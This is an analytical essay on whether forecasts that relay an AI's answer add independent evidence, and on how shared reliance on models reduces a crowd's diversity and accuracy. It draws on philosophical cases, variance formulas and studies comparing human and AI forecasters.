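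Barnett's second case avoids that problem. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, and Dawn judges it by their head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies either. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. An outsider should regard the two as equally likely, because chickens that only the strut method gets wrong are as common as chickens that only Dawn's method gets wrong. Without Dawn's judgment, the outsider should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million had applied the strut method.

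Nobody in this case is irrational or has copied anyone else. The millions might have discovered the method separately and never met. Each has formed an independent judgment, but because they use the same method, they will all get the same chickens wrong. The same could be true of forecasters in different countries who rely on the same AI without knowing of one another.

Barnett concludes that whatever evidence Chad's answer adds depends on what the outsider could have predicted. If the outsider could already be certain of Chad's answer from knowing Beth's, it adds nothing. Likewise, if a forecaster's 7% guarantees that a follower will also say 7%, the follower's forecast adds no evidence for someone who has seen the first.

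If Chad checks Beth's answers but never changes one, the outsider can still predict his answer from Beth's with certainty, so his checking adds no evidence. His agreement does add evidence if he catches half of Beth's mistakes, because the prediction is then no longer certain, as in the last row of the table.

Suppose Chad vets Beth by looking into how good she is at logic, then copies her answer without checking it. His agreement is evidence to an outsider that he thought well of her, but it adds nothing if the outsider already knows that. Barnett notes that Chad could approve of Beth and then miss the exam through illness, and his approval would be just as good a reason to trust her. Lackey was right to value Chad's assessment of Beth, because that assessment provides the evidence.

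Another of Barnett's cases shows that an opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. Chad rolls a die, then writes the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six and copies her answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure what Chad will write, and he is right more often than not if Beth is reliable. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether the die landed on six. Barnett explains this by saying that Chad's answer mixes a source already known with an irrelevant one. Goldman's ratio gives the same result more directly, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. This makes the ratio the better test, though predictability is often easier to judge.

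Chad's dice also show that randomly changing a relayed forecast doesn't make it new evidence. Moving the AI's 7% up or down by a point makes the copy harder to recognise, but it adds no information about respiratory infections.

Unlike Barnett's chicken experts, people do make mistakes when they apply a method or pass on a message, so a second person can be useful even without a separate source. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an example in which two friends say there will be a storm. An outsider who starts out 50% confident of a storm becomes 68% confident after the first friend's report. The second report raises this to 82% if the second friend saw a different weather forecast, and to 76% if both friends saw the same one.

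The second friend helps in the shared case because the first might have misreported the forecast. (The forecast is right 80% of the time, and the figures imply that each friend passes it on correctly 80% of the time.) Once it is clear what the forecast was, further friends add nothing, and confidence can never go above the forecast's 80%. Likewise, a second relayer can confirm what an AI answered, and perhaps show whether it gives the same answer when asked again. This is somewhat useful to a person who has no access to the AI, but adds very little for someone who can ask it directly.

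### Three people who submit the same answer

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and everyone knows this. It answers yes, and three people each submit yes. The first always relays the AI's answer. The second tested several AIs, chose this one and now relays its answers. The third works through the AI's reasoning and would have overridden a bad answer.

The person who always relays the AI adds nothing. An outsider who knows the AI's answer was at 80% before and should stay there.

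The person who tested several AIs did something useful, but the outsider already knows how reliable this AI is, so the submission adds no evidence here either. It would add evidence if the tests covered questions with no published results and the outsider had no other way to learn how the tests came out. Someone who picked the AI from a public leaderboard, as a forecaster easily can, only repeats what the leaderboard shows. Whether the relayer deserves credit for that choice is a separate question.

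Someone who would have overridden a bad answer has assessed it rather than merely relayed it. If they catch half of the AI's mistakes and never reject a correct answer, their agreement raises the outsider's confidence in the answer to 89%. If they never catch a mistake, their agreement adds no evidence, however carefully they read.

All three submissions say yes. They differ in what each person would have done if the AI had been wrong, and we can't tell that from one matching answer. Pilditch and colleagues make a related point about groups of sources. People may agree because they saw the same evidence, talked to each other or had similar training. These causes can produce the same pattern of agreement but require different adjustments.

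An outsider who cannot tell relayers from careful checkers can still estimate how common each is. Suppose half of people always relay the AI's answer, and the other half check it and catch half of its mistakes. A randomly chosen person would then agree with the AI 100% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. If the outsider was 80% confident in the AI's answer, hearing one such person agree would raise that to about 84%. This gives a careful checker's agreement less weight than it deserves and a relayer's more.

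A long record would help show whether someone uses their own judgment, especially if it included where they departed from the AI and who was right. It would not show whether they relayed a particular answer, because people can relay on some questions and think hard about others. Barnett imagines that Chad copies Beth's answer whenever she notes that she is 90% sure, her highest level, and otherwise solves the problem himself. Only the answers he works out himself add evidence to hers. An entrant who checks the AI's answers only when they sound unsure would produce a similar mixture.

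An outsider without any such information needs a default. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent until they have evidence against it, which would allow them to count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share an influence, directly or indirectly, even when neither has influenced the other. He made this argument in 2001, and it is even more persuasive for forecasters who all have access to the same few AI systems. If an organiser averages everyone's forecasts anyway, the effect depends on how many forecasters share a source and how good that source is.

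## What happens to a crowd's forecast when many members relay the same model?

The average of many forecasts is often more accurate than nearly all of the individual forecasts, because people miss in different directions. If one person puts the chance of an event 15 points too high and another puts it 15 points too low, their average is exactly right. People who relay the same AI forecast all make the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. But the AI's forecast may be much better than their own would have been, so it takes some arithmetic to tell whether the crowd's average gets better or worse.

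### Why averaging works and when it stops

Here, a forecaster's error on a question means the gap between their probability and the best one anybody could have given with the information available. If the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero over many questions, their variance is the average of their squares. A variance of 0.04 corresponds to a typical miss of 20 percentage points, since 0.2² = 0.04. This variance is also how much the errors add to the forecaster's expected Brier score, by the algebra that makes the score proper.

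If n people have independent errors of variance v, the error of their average has variance v/n. With a hundred people and a variance of 0.04, the average has an error variance of 0.0004, which means a typical error of 2 percentage points.

Correlated errors tend to fall on the same questions and in the same direction, so they cancel less. If the errors of every pair of people have correlation r, then

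variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many fully independent people would produce an equally accurate average:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A crowd of n forecasters counts as n independent ones when the correlation r is 0, and as one when r is 1. Even moderate correlation greatly reduces the effective number. At r = 0.3, ten forecasters count as about 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A million still count as only about 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

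### A hundred people and one AI

Suppose a hundred people make unbiased forecasts with independent errors of variance 0.04. An AI's errors are independent of theirs and have variance 0.01, a typical miss of 10 points. Anyone who replaces their own forecast with the AI's cuts their typical miss from 20 points to 10.

If a share f of the hundred relays, the AI's error has weight f in the average, and everybody else's error has a weight of 1/100. The variance of the average is

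0.01f² + 0.0004(1 − f)

The variance of the crowd's forecast is 0.0004 when nobody relays the model, 0.0027 when half the people do (a typical miss of about 5 percentage points), and 0.01 when everyone does. When half relay, fifty people have improved their own forecasts, but the variance of the crowd's forecast is nearly seven times as large as when nobody relays.

A crowd with one, two or three relayers forecasts slightly better than a crowd with none, because the AI is as good as four people and giving it a little extra weight helps. A crowd with four relayers does as well as one with none, and a crowd with five does worse. A contest that scores entrants on their own forecasts gives them no incentive to keep the number of relayers to three or fewer.

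The example flatters the human crowd, though. Real forecasters read the same news and have some of the same blind spots. Suppose that 0.01 of each person's variance comes from an error that all humans share, and the remaining 0.03 is their own. Any two people's errors then have a correlation of 0.25, so the hundred are worth only 3.9 independent people. The variance of the average becomes

0.01f² + 0.01(1 − f)² + 0.0003(1 − f)

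| Share relaying | Variance if human errors are independent | Variance if humans share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | 0.0103 |
| 25% | 0.0009 | 0.0065 |
| 50% | 0.0027 | 0.00515 |
| 75% | 0.0057 | 0.0063 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If humans share an error, the best crowd is about half relayers. The AI's error and the shared human error are equally large and independent, so mixing them partly cancels both. The AI is the same in both columns. Relaying helps in the second because the human crowd has a large error that adding more humans cannot remove.

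An AI that learned from human writing may well make some of the same mistakes as people, which would reduce this benefit. If its errors correlated at 0.5 with the shared human error and half the crowd relayed its forecast, the variance would be 0.00765. If the correlation were 1, the variance would be about 0.01 whatever share of the crowd relayed it.

A crowd can benefit from the AI without anyone relaying its forecast. If all hundred people submit their own judgments and the organiser gives the crowd's average and the AI's forecast equal weight, the variance is 0.00508, slightly lower than with fifty relayers. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found a similar advantage in keeping the two sources separate. Showing the median human forecast to two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, made their forecasts 17 to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

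Relayers who question the same model separately may get somewhat different answers, because its output varies from run to run. Averaging their answers removes this variation but leaves the errors the model makes every time. If run-to-run variation made up 0.002 of the AI's variance of 0.01, averaging the answers of a hundred relayers would reduce the variance to about 0.008, and adding more relayers would hardly reduce it further.

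### When the crowd's forecast is a median

Many forecasting sites report the median, the middle forecast when all of them are put in order. A few wild guesses affect a median less than a mean, but if more than half of the members relay the same forecast from a model, that forecast becomes the median.

Suppose 51 of 100 people enter a forecast of 7%. When all 100 forecasts are sorted by size, those 51 sit next to each other and must include the 50th and 51st, whose average is the median. The median is therefore 7% whatever the other 49 people enter.

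Even with fewer relayers, the median tends to stay at the AI's number. If 40 of 100 people enter 7%, the median moves only if at least 50 of the other 60 are on the same side of 7%, which could happen if nearly all of them found the AI's answer absurd. If 45 of them were above 7% and 15 below, the median would still be 7%, whereas the mean would move up.

Relayers don't need to agree exactly to set the crowd's median. If more than half of the forecasts lie between 7% and 8.8%, the median must too. Where recent forecasts count for more, as in Metaculus's Community Prediction, relayers need only hold more than half of the weight. A relayer who can refresh a forecast in a minute may well update more often, and so carry more weight, than someone who has to read the news first.

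### Experiments with AI-assisted forecasters

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice makes a human crowd less accurate. In November 2023, 991 people recruited through Prolific forecast six quantities, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the rouble's exchange rate at the end of the year. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

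The average error was 24% smaller in the superforecasting group than in the control group, and 28% smaller in the group with the biased assistant. The researchers had predicted that the crowd forecasts would nevertheless be less accurate, because an AI might anchor many people to similar numbers. But neither assistant made its group's crowd forecast, measured as the median, less accurate. The average error of these forecasts was 0.52 for the superforecasting group, 0.41 for the biased-assistant group and 0.55 for the control group, on a standardised scale where lower is better.

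One question, about Bitcoin's network hash rate, strongly affected that result. The hash rate measures the computing power behind the currency, and some people may have confused it with the Bitcoin price. Without that question, the crowd errors were 0.11 for the superforecasting group, 0.28 for the biased group and 0.15 for the control group. The biased assistant's users were still individually more accurate than the control group (errors of 0.47 against 0.67), but their crowd error was nearly twice the control group's.

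This result is what the math would lead us to expect when many people rely on one flawed source. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for direct forecasts, it overshot on all six questions, by between 13% and 471%, so people who followed it would have tended to err in the same direction. But the researchers excluded the Bitcoin question only after seeing the results, and they concluded that the data show no consistent effect on crowds in either direction.

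The experiment measured diversity only indirectly, by how much the sizes of people's errors varied. They varied less in both GPT-4 groups than in the control group on every question. On the question about the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December, the standard deviation among the biased assistant's users was a tenth of the control group's. People may have been converging on the AI's answers, or the assistants might just have prevented wild guesses. When the researchers averaged each person's errors over all six questions, the averages varied more in the superforecasting group than in the control group, so the evidence for lost diversity is mixed.

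Participants could also choose how much to use the assistant, so each group probably included some people who relayed its advice, some who adapted it and some who ignored it. To test the effect of relaying itself, a study would have to assign a known share of a crowd to submit the AI's number.

### Relaying different models

A crowd might preserve some diversity if its members relay forecasts from different AIs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting systems, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. If an AI's forecast errors have a variance of 0.01, averaging its forecast with a copy leaves the variance at 0.01. Averaging it with a forecast whose errors are independent and have a variance of 0.02 reduces the variance to 0.0075.

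Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

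Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on them more often than if they picked at random. It is more worrying that accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, relayers who all switch to the best available models will have smaller but less diverse errors. Models can also be almost identical without any public sign of it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

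In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number of opinions to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

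By a similar calculation, ten human answers per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the human majority's answer was counted as correct. When an item's sentences are ambiguous, a model's "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

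Choosing models from different companies did very little to make their errors less correlated. Errors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, the highest of any pair. Having the models reason step by step before answering slightly raised the average correlation.

Discussion between models can still improve their answers if the models are different enough. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss questions in groups of three. When they estimated how many disks were in a jar, the figure they agreed on was more accurate than the average of their first guesses. Groups of clones of one model did not benefit from discussion. People who relay the same model's answers are therefore unlikely to gain much from comparing them.

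Most of these results are about classification or general knowledge, and forecasting errors could be more or less correlated. Two models that search the news may find different articles, which should make their errors less correlated, or they may both find the same betting odds and so make similar errors.

### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A crowd of AI forecasts can become less accurate as it grows. In Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against professional forecasters, while the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. The bots would score about −12.08 on a question if they gave 62% to something that then happened and the professionals gave it 70%.

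In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored similarly. Larger teams did progressively worse until scores levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus chose each team's members by their results on other questions, so hindsight does not explain the smaller teams' better scores.

Metaculus suggests that the larger teams did worse because they included less skilled bots. Some difference in quality must be part of the explanation, because correlation alone can't account for the result. If all the bots were equally good and their errors equally correlated, adding more of them would help less and less, but it would never make the average worse.

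Low quality is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the organiser took a mean and every bot's errors were unbiased and independent, the errors would largely cancel. The other 264 bots would then need more than 28 times the error variance of the top ten before including them made the forecast worse. Metaculus actually uses medians and a logarithmic score, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the weaker bots also erred in the same direction.

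That could happen in obvious ways. In the spring, 62 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own, which share a basic prompt. Other bot makers can choose from the same few leading models and news services. A contest full of people relaying forecasts from whatever chatbot they already pay for would probably look more like the 274 bots than the top ten.

### When a better source outweighs lost diversity

A relayer could reply that diversity has no value in itself. People want an accurate forecast, and one excellent source may be more accurate than a hundred varied but mediocre opinions.

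There is good evidence that accuracy can matter more than independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two AI models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared mistakes is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

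Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests of 15 models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second way of measuring the models' judgments, shared mistakes rose slightly. Using a classifier to read the models' internal activations, instead of using their written answers, cut shared mistakes from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came entirely from better accuracy, since the errors became slightly more correlated.

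For a crowd, the reply works under some conditions. If everyone relays, the variance of the crowd's error is the AI's own, which we can call a. If nobody relays, it is s + u/n, where s is the variance of the error that people share, u is the variance of their individual errors and n is the number of people. A crowd of relayers is more accurate than a crowd of people using their own judgment if

a < s + u/n

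In the example where people's errors are independent, s is zero, u is 0.04 and a is 0.01. Universal relaying then beats universal independence only in groups of fewer than four. If those are the only two options, a committee of three should relay the AI, but a crowd of a hundred should not. If people share an error of variance 0.01, universal relaying is better at any group size.

But a mixture of the AI's forecast and the human crowd's might be better than either alone. If an organiser can choose the weights, giving the human crowd some weight improves on the AI alone as long as the correlation between their errors is less than the AI's typical miss divided by the human crowd's. If the AI typically misses by 5 points and the human crowd by 10, the correlation has to be below 0.5. This threshold falls as the AI gets better, so with a good enough AI, adding a human crowd would make the forecast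 worse even if their errors were only partly correlated.

Forecasting had not clearly reached that point by summer 2026. The best bots and the professionals on Metaculus were about equally accurate as teams, so a mixture of the two should beat either one unless their errors are almost perfectly correlated. The errors could be highly correlated if the bots mostly repackage market prices or other human forecasts. In that case, the bots' accuracy would also depend on people continuing to make their own forecasts.

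To apply any of these conditions, an organiser needs a record of the AI's errors on similar questions. An organiser who knows only that a model is new and impressive can't estimate *a*, let alone how the AI's errors correlate with the crowd's.

### How agreement misleads a reader

Someone who sees a hundred closely bunched forecasts will naturally think the crowd is confident and probably right. A standard way to estimate the error of an average forecast is to divide the standard deviation of the forecasts by the square root of their number. This works well if the forecasts are independent and unbiased.

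In the first example, when nobody relays the model, the spread is 20 points and the estimated error of the average is 2 points, which is correct. If half the people relay it, the spread narrows to about 15 points and the estimated error falls to 1.5 points, but the average's typical error rises to about 5. If 90 people relay it, the estimated error is 0.7 points and the typical error is 9. As more people relay the model, the crowd appears more certain but becomes less accurate.

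The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns independent voters who are each right more than half the time. As their number grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out what such a panel looks like to a person who sees the votes but doesn't know the answer. They define a split as at least two votes on each side. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p,

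P(split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

Even excellent panels often split. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel splits on about 61% of questions. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. This never happens at 80% accuracy or above. For advisers who are right 70% of the time, it first happens with a panel of 14.

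Independent advisers should disagree fairly often, so too little disagreement, which Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit", is a warning sign. Ten independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on fewer than 3% of questions. If ten such people keep giving unanimous verdicts, they probably share a source. Easy questions and differences in ability can also reduce disagreement, so a reader would have to allow for those first. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring the deficit in real panels to later work.

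If all ten people relay the same AI, they will be unanimous every time and right 70% of the time. A reader who mistook them for independent advisers would estimate a 99.98% chance that they were right. Even one relayer can cause trouble on a smaller panel. If the AI is already one of three members, a person who relays it gives it two of the three votes.

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' votes had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

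A split among independent advisers can be better evidence than unanimity among advisers who all relay the same model. If 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right. If all 14 relay the answer of one AI that is right 70% of the time, they will all agree, but their answer will have only a 70% chance of being right.

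## Would people do better by adding their own judgment?

Experiments have often found that when an AI forecasts better than the person using it, the person does worse by changing its forecast than by submitting it unchanged.

### When adding a person made predictions worse

On Kickstarter, people pledge money towards products that are not yet on sale. In autumn 2025, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, 2026) compared how well people and AI models could predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the result. The people and the models worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

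Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). 346 managers recruited online together made the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without any technology.

The ranking by the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, although the paper elsewhere gives the best human figure as roughly 60%.

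Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this danger the "augmentation trap". "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar said in Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the University of Michigan's account of the research. The only pair that scored higher than Gemini alone combined it with another AI, GPT-5 Mini, and its score of 0.77 was not reliably better.

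Thirty projects is a small sample, and even the gap between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063. Nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would win, and Anthropic's Claude models, which do well on general benchmarks, came near the bottom of the AI ranking. But the models averaged about 0.51, so someone who passed on the outputs of a randomly chosen model could have expected to do about as well as the best investor.

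The managers also did well on one measure. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. This measure depends heavily on a few big successes, because one project raised $481,926, more than a third of all the money.

The experiment tested averaging after the fact, so nobody saw Gemini's ranking and tried to improve it. Csaszar and colleagues limit their warning to well-defined tasks with standardised information, where the AI is already far ahead. A real investor might also have information from meeting the founders or trying the product.

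### How much to adjust

Adjusting an AI's forecast in the right direction improves the expected Brier score only if the adjustment is less than twice as large as it should be. Suppose the AI gives an event a 60% chance, and the best possible forecast is 70%. Moving to 75% reduces the error from 10 points to 5, but moving to 85% increases it to 15.

Over many questions, suppose a person moves the AI's forecasts by d, and the move that was actually needed averages k × d. The expected Brier score then changes by

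d² × (1 − 2k)

Lower scores are better, so the adjustments help only if k is more than a half. If the person knows nothing that the AI has missed, k is zero and every 10-point move adds 0.01 to the score.

To improve on the AI's forecast, people need information it lacks, and they have to give that information about the right weight. Too much weight can make the forecast worse. Suppose someone wants to move the forecast by 10 points, but their information justifies only a third of that on average. Moving it the full 10 points worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.0033, while moving it 3.3 points improves the score by about 0.0011.

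The best investor in the Kickstarter study had some skill but probably little that Gemini lacked. If we treat rank correlations like ordinary ones, an equal average of the two scores

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2(1 + c))

where c is the correlation between the two rankings. A result of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58. In that case the investor deserved only about 5% of the weight, and using that weight would have raised Gemini's 0.74 by less than 0.001. If the investor had been just as accurate but had a correlation of only 0.2 with Gemini, an equal average would have scored 0.77.

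People can more easily add something useful when they have information the AI lacks. For example, an hour after the AI searched the news, a forecaster in Kathmandu may hear that a candidate has withdrawn. Even then, it may be better to tell the AI and ask again than to guess how much the forecast should change.

### When people do add something

People seem to add most when they are already better than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

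The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but where the AI alone did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Someone who simply passes on the AI's output gets the AI's score, so people in that second group of experiments would have done considerably better by doing so. The true loss may be a little smaller, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

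Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. In both tasks, people saw the AI's answer and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have scored at most 81% on the bird pictures by always using their own answer or always using the AI's, so they must have had some sense of which pictures to trust the AI on. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

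The same team has since automated the review. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

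The experiments may understate what people could learn to add. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten had conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went. When people got both this feedback and AI explanations, the combination did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an effect size of about 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31.

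None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Learning also doesn't necessarily make people more independent. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with the AI when it was better and they had useful signals.

Seeing several AIs' answers can help too. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They answered once alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. People's first answers were right about 64% of the time, and they had no information about the cases beyond the profiles.

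With one AI adviser, people averaged 70.6% on the income task, about what they would have scored by passing on its answers. On the dating task, the median person scored 64%, and most people would have done better by passing on the adviser's answers. With three advisers, the scores rose to 73.7% on income and 68% on dating, but there was no clear improvement on the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than three. People may not deserve credit for the gains, because a majority vote of three different models can be more accurate than any one of them.

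Agreement among the AIs also misled people. When all three were wrong about someone's income, people whose first answer had been right kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three gave a different answer from the others.

In prediction markets that Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran in April 2023, people did have information that the machines lacked (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). Traders bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The AI traders were specialised programs trained on 402 earlier replications, and saw only 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and details of its authors. The human traders were researchers in the relevant field and had the full text.

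The table shows the average gap between a market's final price and the outcome (1 if the finding held up, 0 if not) for the three fields that had all three types of market. Lower is better, and a market that priced every finding at 0.5 would score 0.5.

| Field | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |

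People were better alone in economics and psychology, and the AI was better alone in sociology. Adding people to the AI market also helped in political science, but it hurt in marketing and education. However, each field had only five findings, and one finding accounts for nearly all of the mixed market's lead over people in sociology. The AI was also a weak opponent. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, an open review by Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026), points out that the AI market predicted success for all 30 findings. Today's language models can read the whole paper, which removes much of the advantage people had in 2023.

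Whether a forecaster should expect to improve on an AI depends on the forecaster and the AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores from ForecastBench. A perfect score is 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AIs 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and untuned general models a little over 61. On these figures, an ordinary person would gain about six points by passing on forecasts from the best specialised AIs, but nothing by passing on those from a general model.

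But the superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the AIs answered later ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that nobody has tested the two on the same questions under the same rules. Metaculus's professionals did answer the same questions as the best bots and roughly tied with them, so their judgment may well add something to the bots' forecasts.

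### Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have found a better judge. Preemptionists, such as Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's verdict should replace them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out how this view would apply to AI. The main argument for this view, based on track records, is that if a source is reliably better than you, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you less accurate. The augmentation trap is an example of this.

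Lange rejects preemption, partly because even an excellent authority may not know something you do. A preemptionist could reply that you should tell the AI what you know. But Lange worries that people will wrongly assume such a successful system has already taken their reasons into account.

Preemption can also keep people trusting a bad source, since they have set aside the reasons that might have exposed it. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, which does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. That seems less true of forecasting systems, which state probabilities and often give pages of reasoning. Csaszar et al. count the written reasoning as an advantage over an investor's gut feeling, because colleagues can inspect and challenge it.

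Lange also objects that a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no grounds for believing it except that the machine produced it. This is a loss of understanding, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is less likely to be right.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the AI's answer is one reason, often a very strong one, to weigh with everything else you know. In practice, Lange would have people defer to a proven AI unless:

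- the question is outside the area in which the AI has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or
- they have independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Someone who weighs evidence perfectly can't expect to do worse than a preemptionist, because they can always give their own reasons no weight. But real people weigh evidence badly. Almost anyone can persuade themselves that the AI has overlooked their hunch, and the hotel-review results suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. They might be more accurate if they always deferred to it.

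The two views will often lead to the same submission, since Lange also tells people to defer when none of the exceptions applies. But Lange's forecaster has to keep looking for exceptions, which takes effort and some knowledge of the subject, and Lange concedes that the approach is demanding. Lange thinks few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, regular reliability checks and some way for users to tell when an exception applies. AI forecasters with long public records meet at least the accuracy requirement better than most AI systems do.

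### What relaying can cost when the score is the same

Harford argues that making a forecast is often valuable, as well as the number it produces. He compares relaying a forecast to having an AI write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who typed the prompt has missed the experience of drafting and redrafting it. Similarly, scenario planning is useful partly because experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who only pastes in probabilities probably wouldn't get that benefit.

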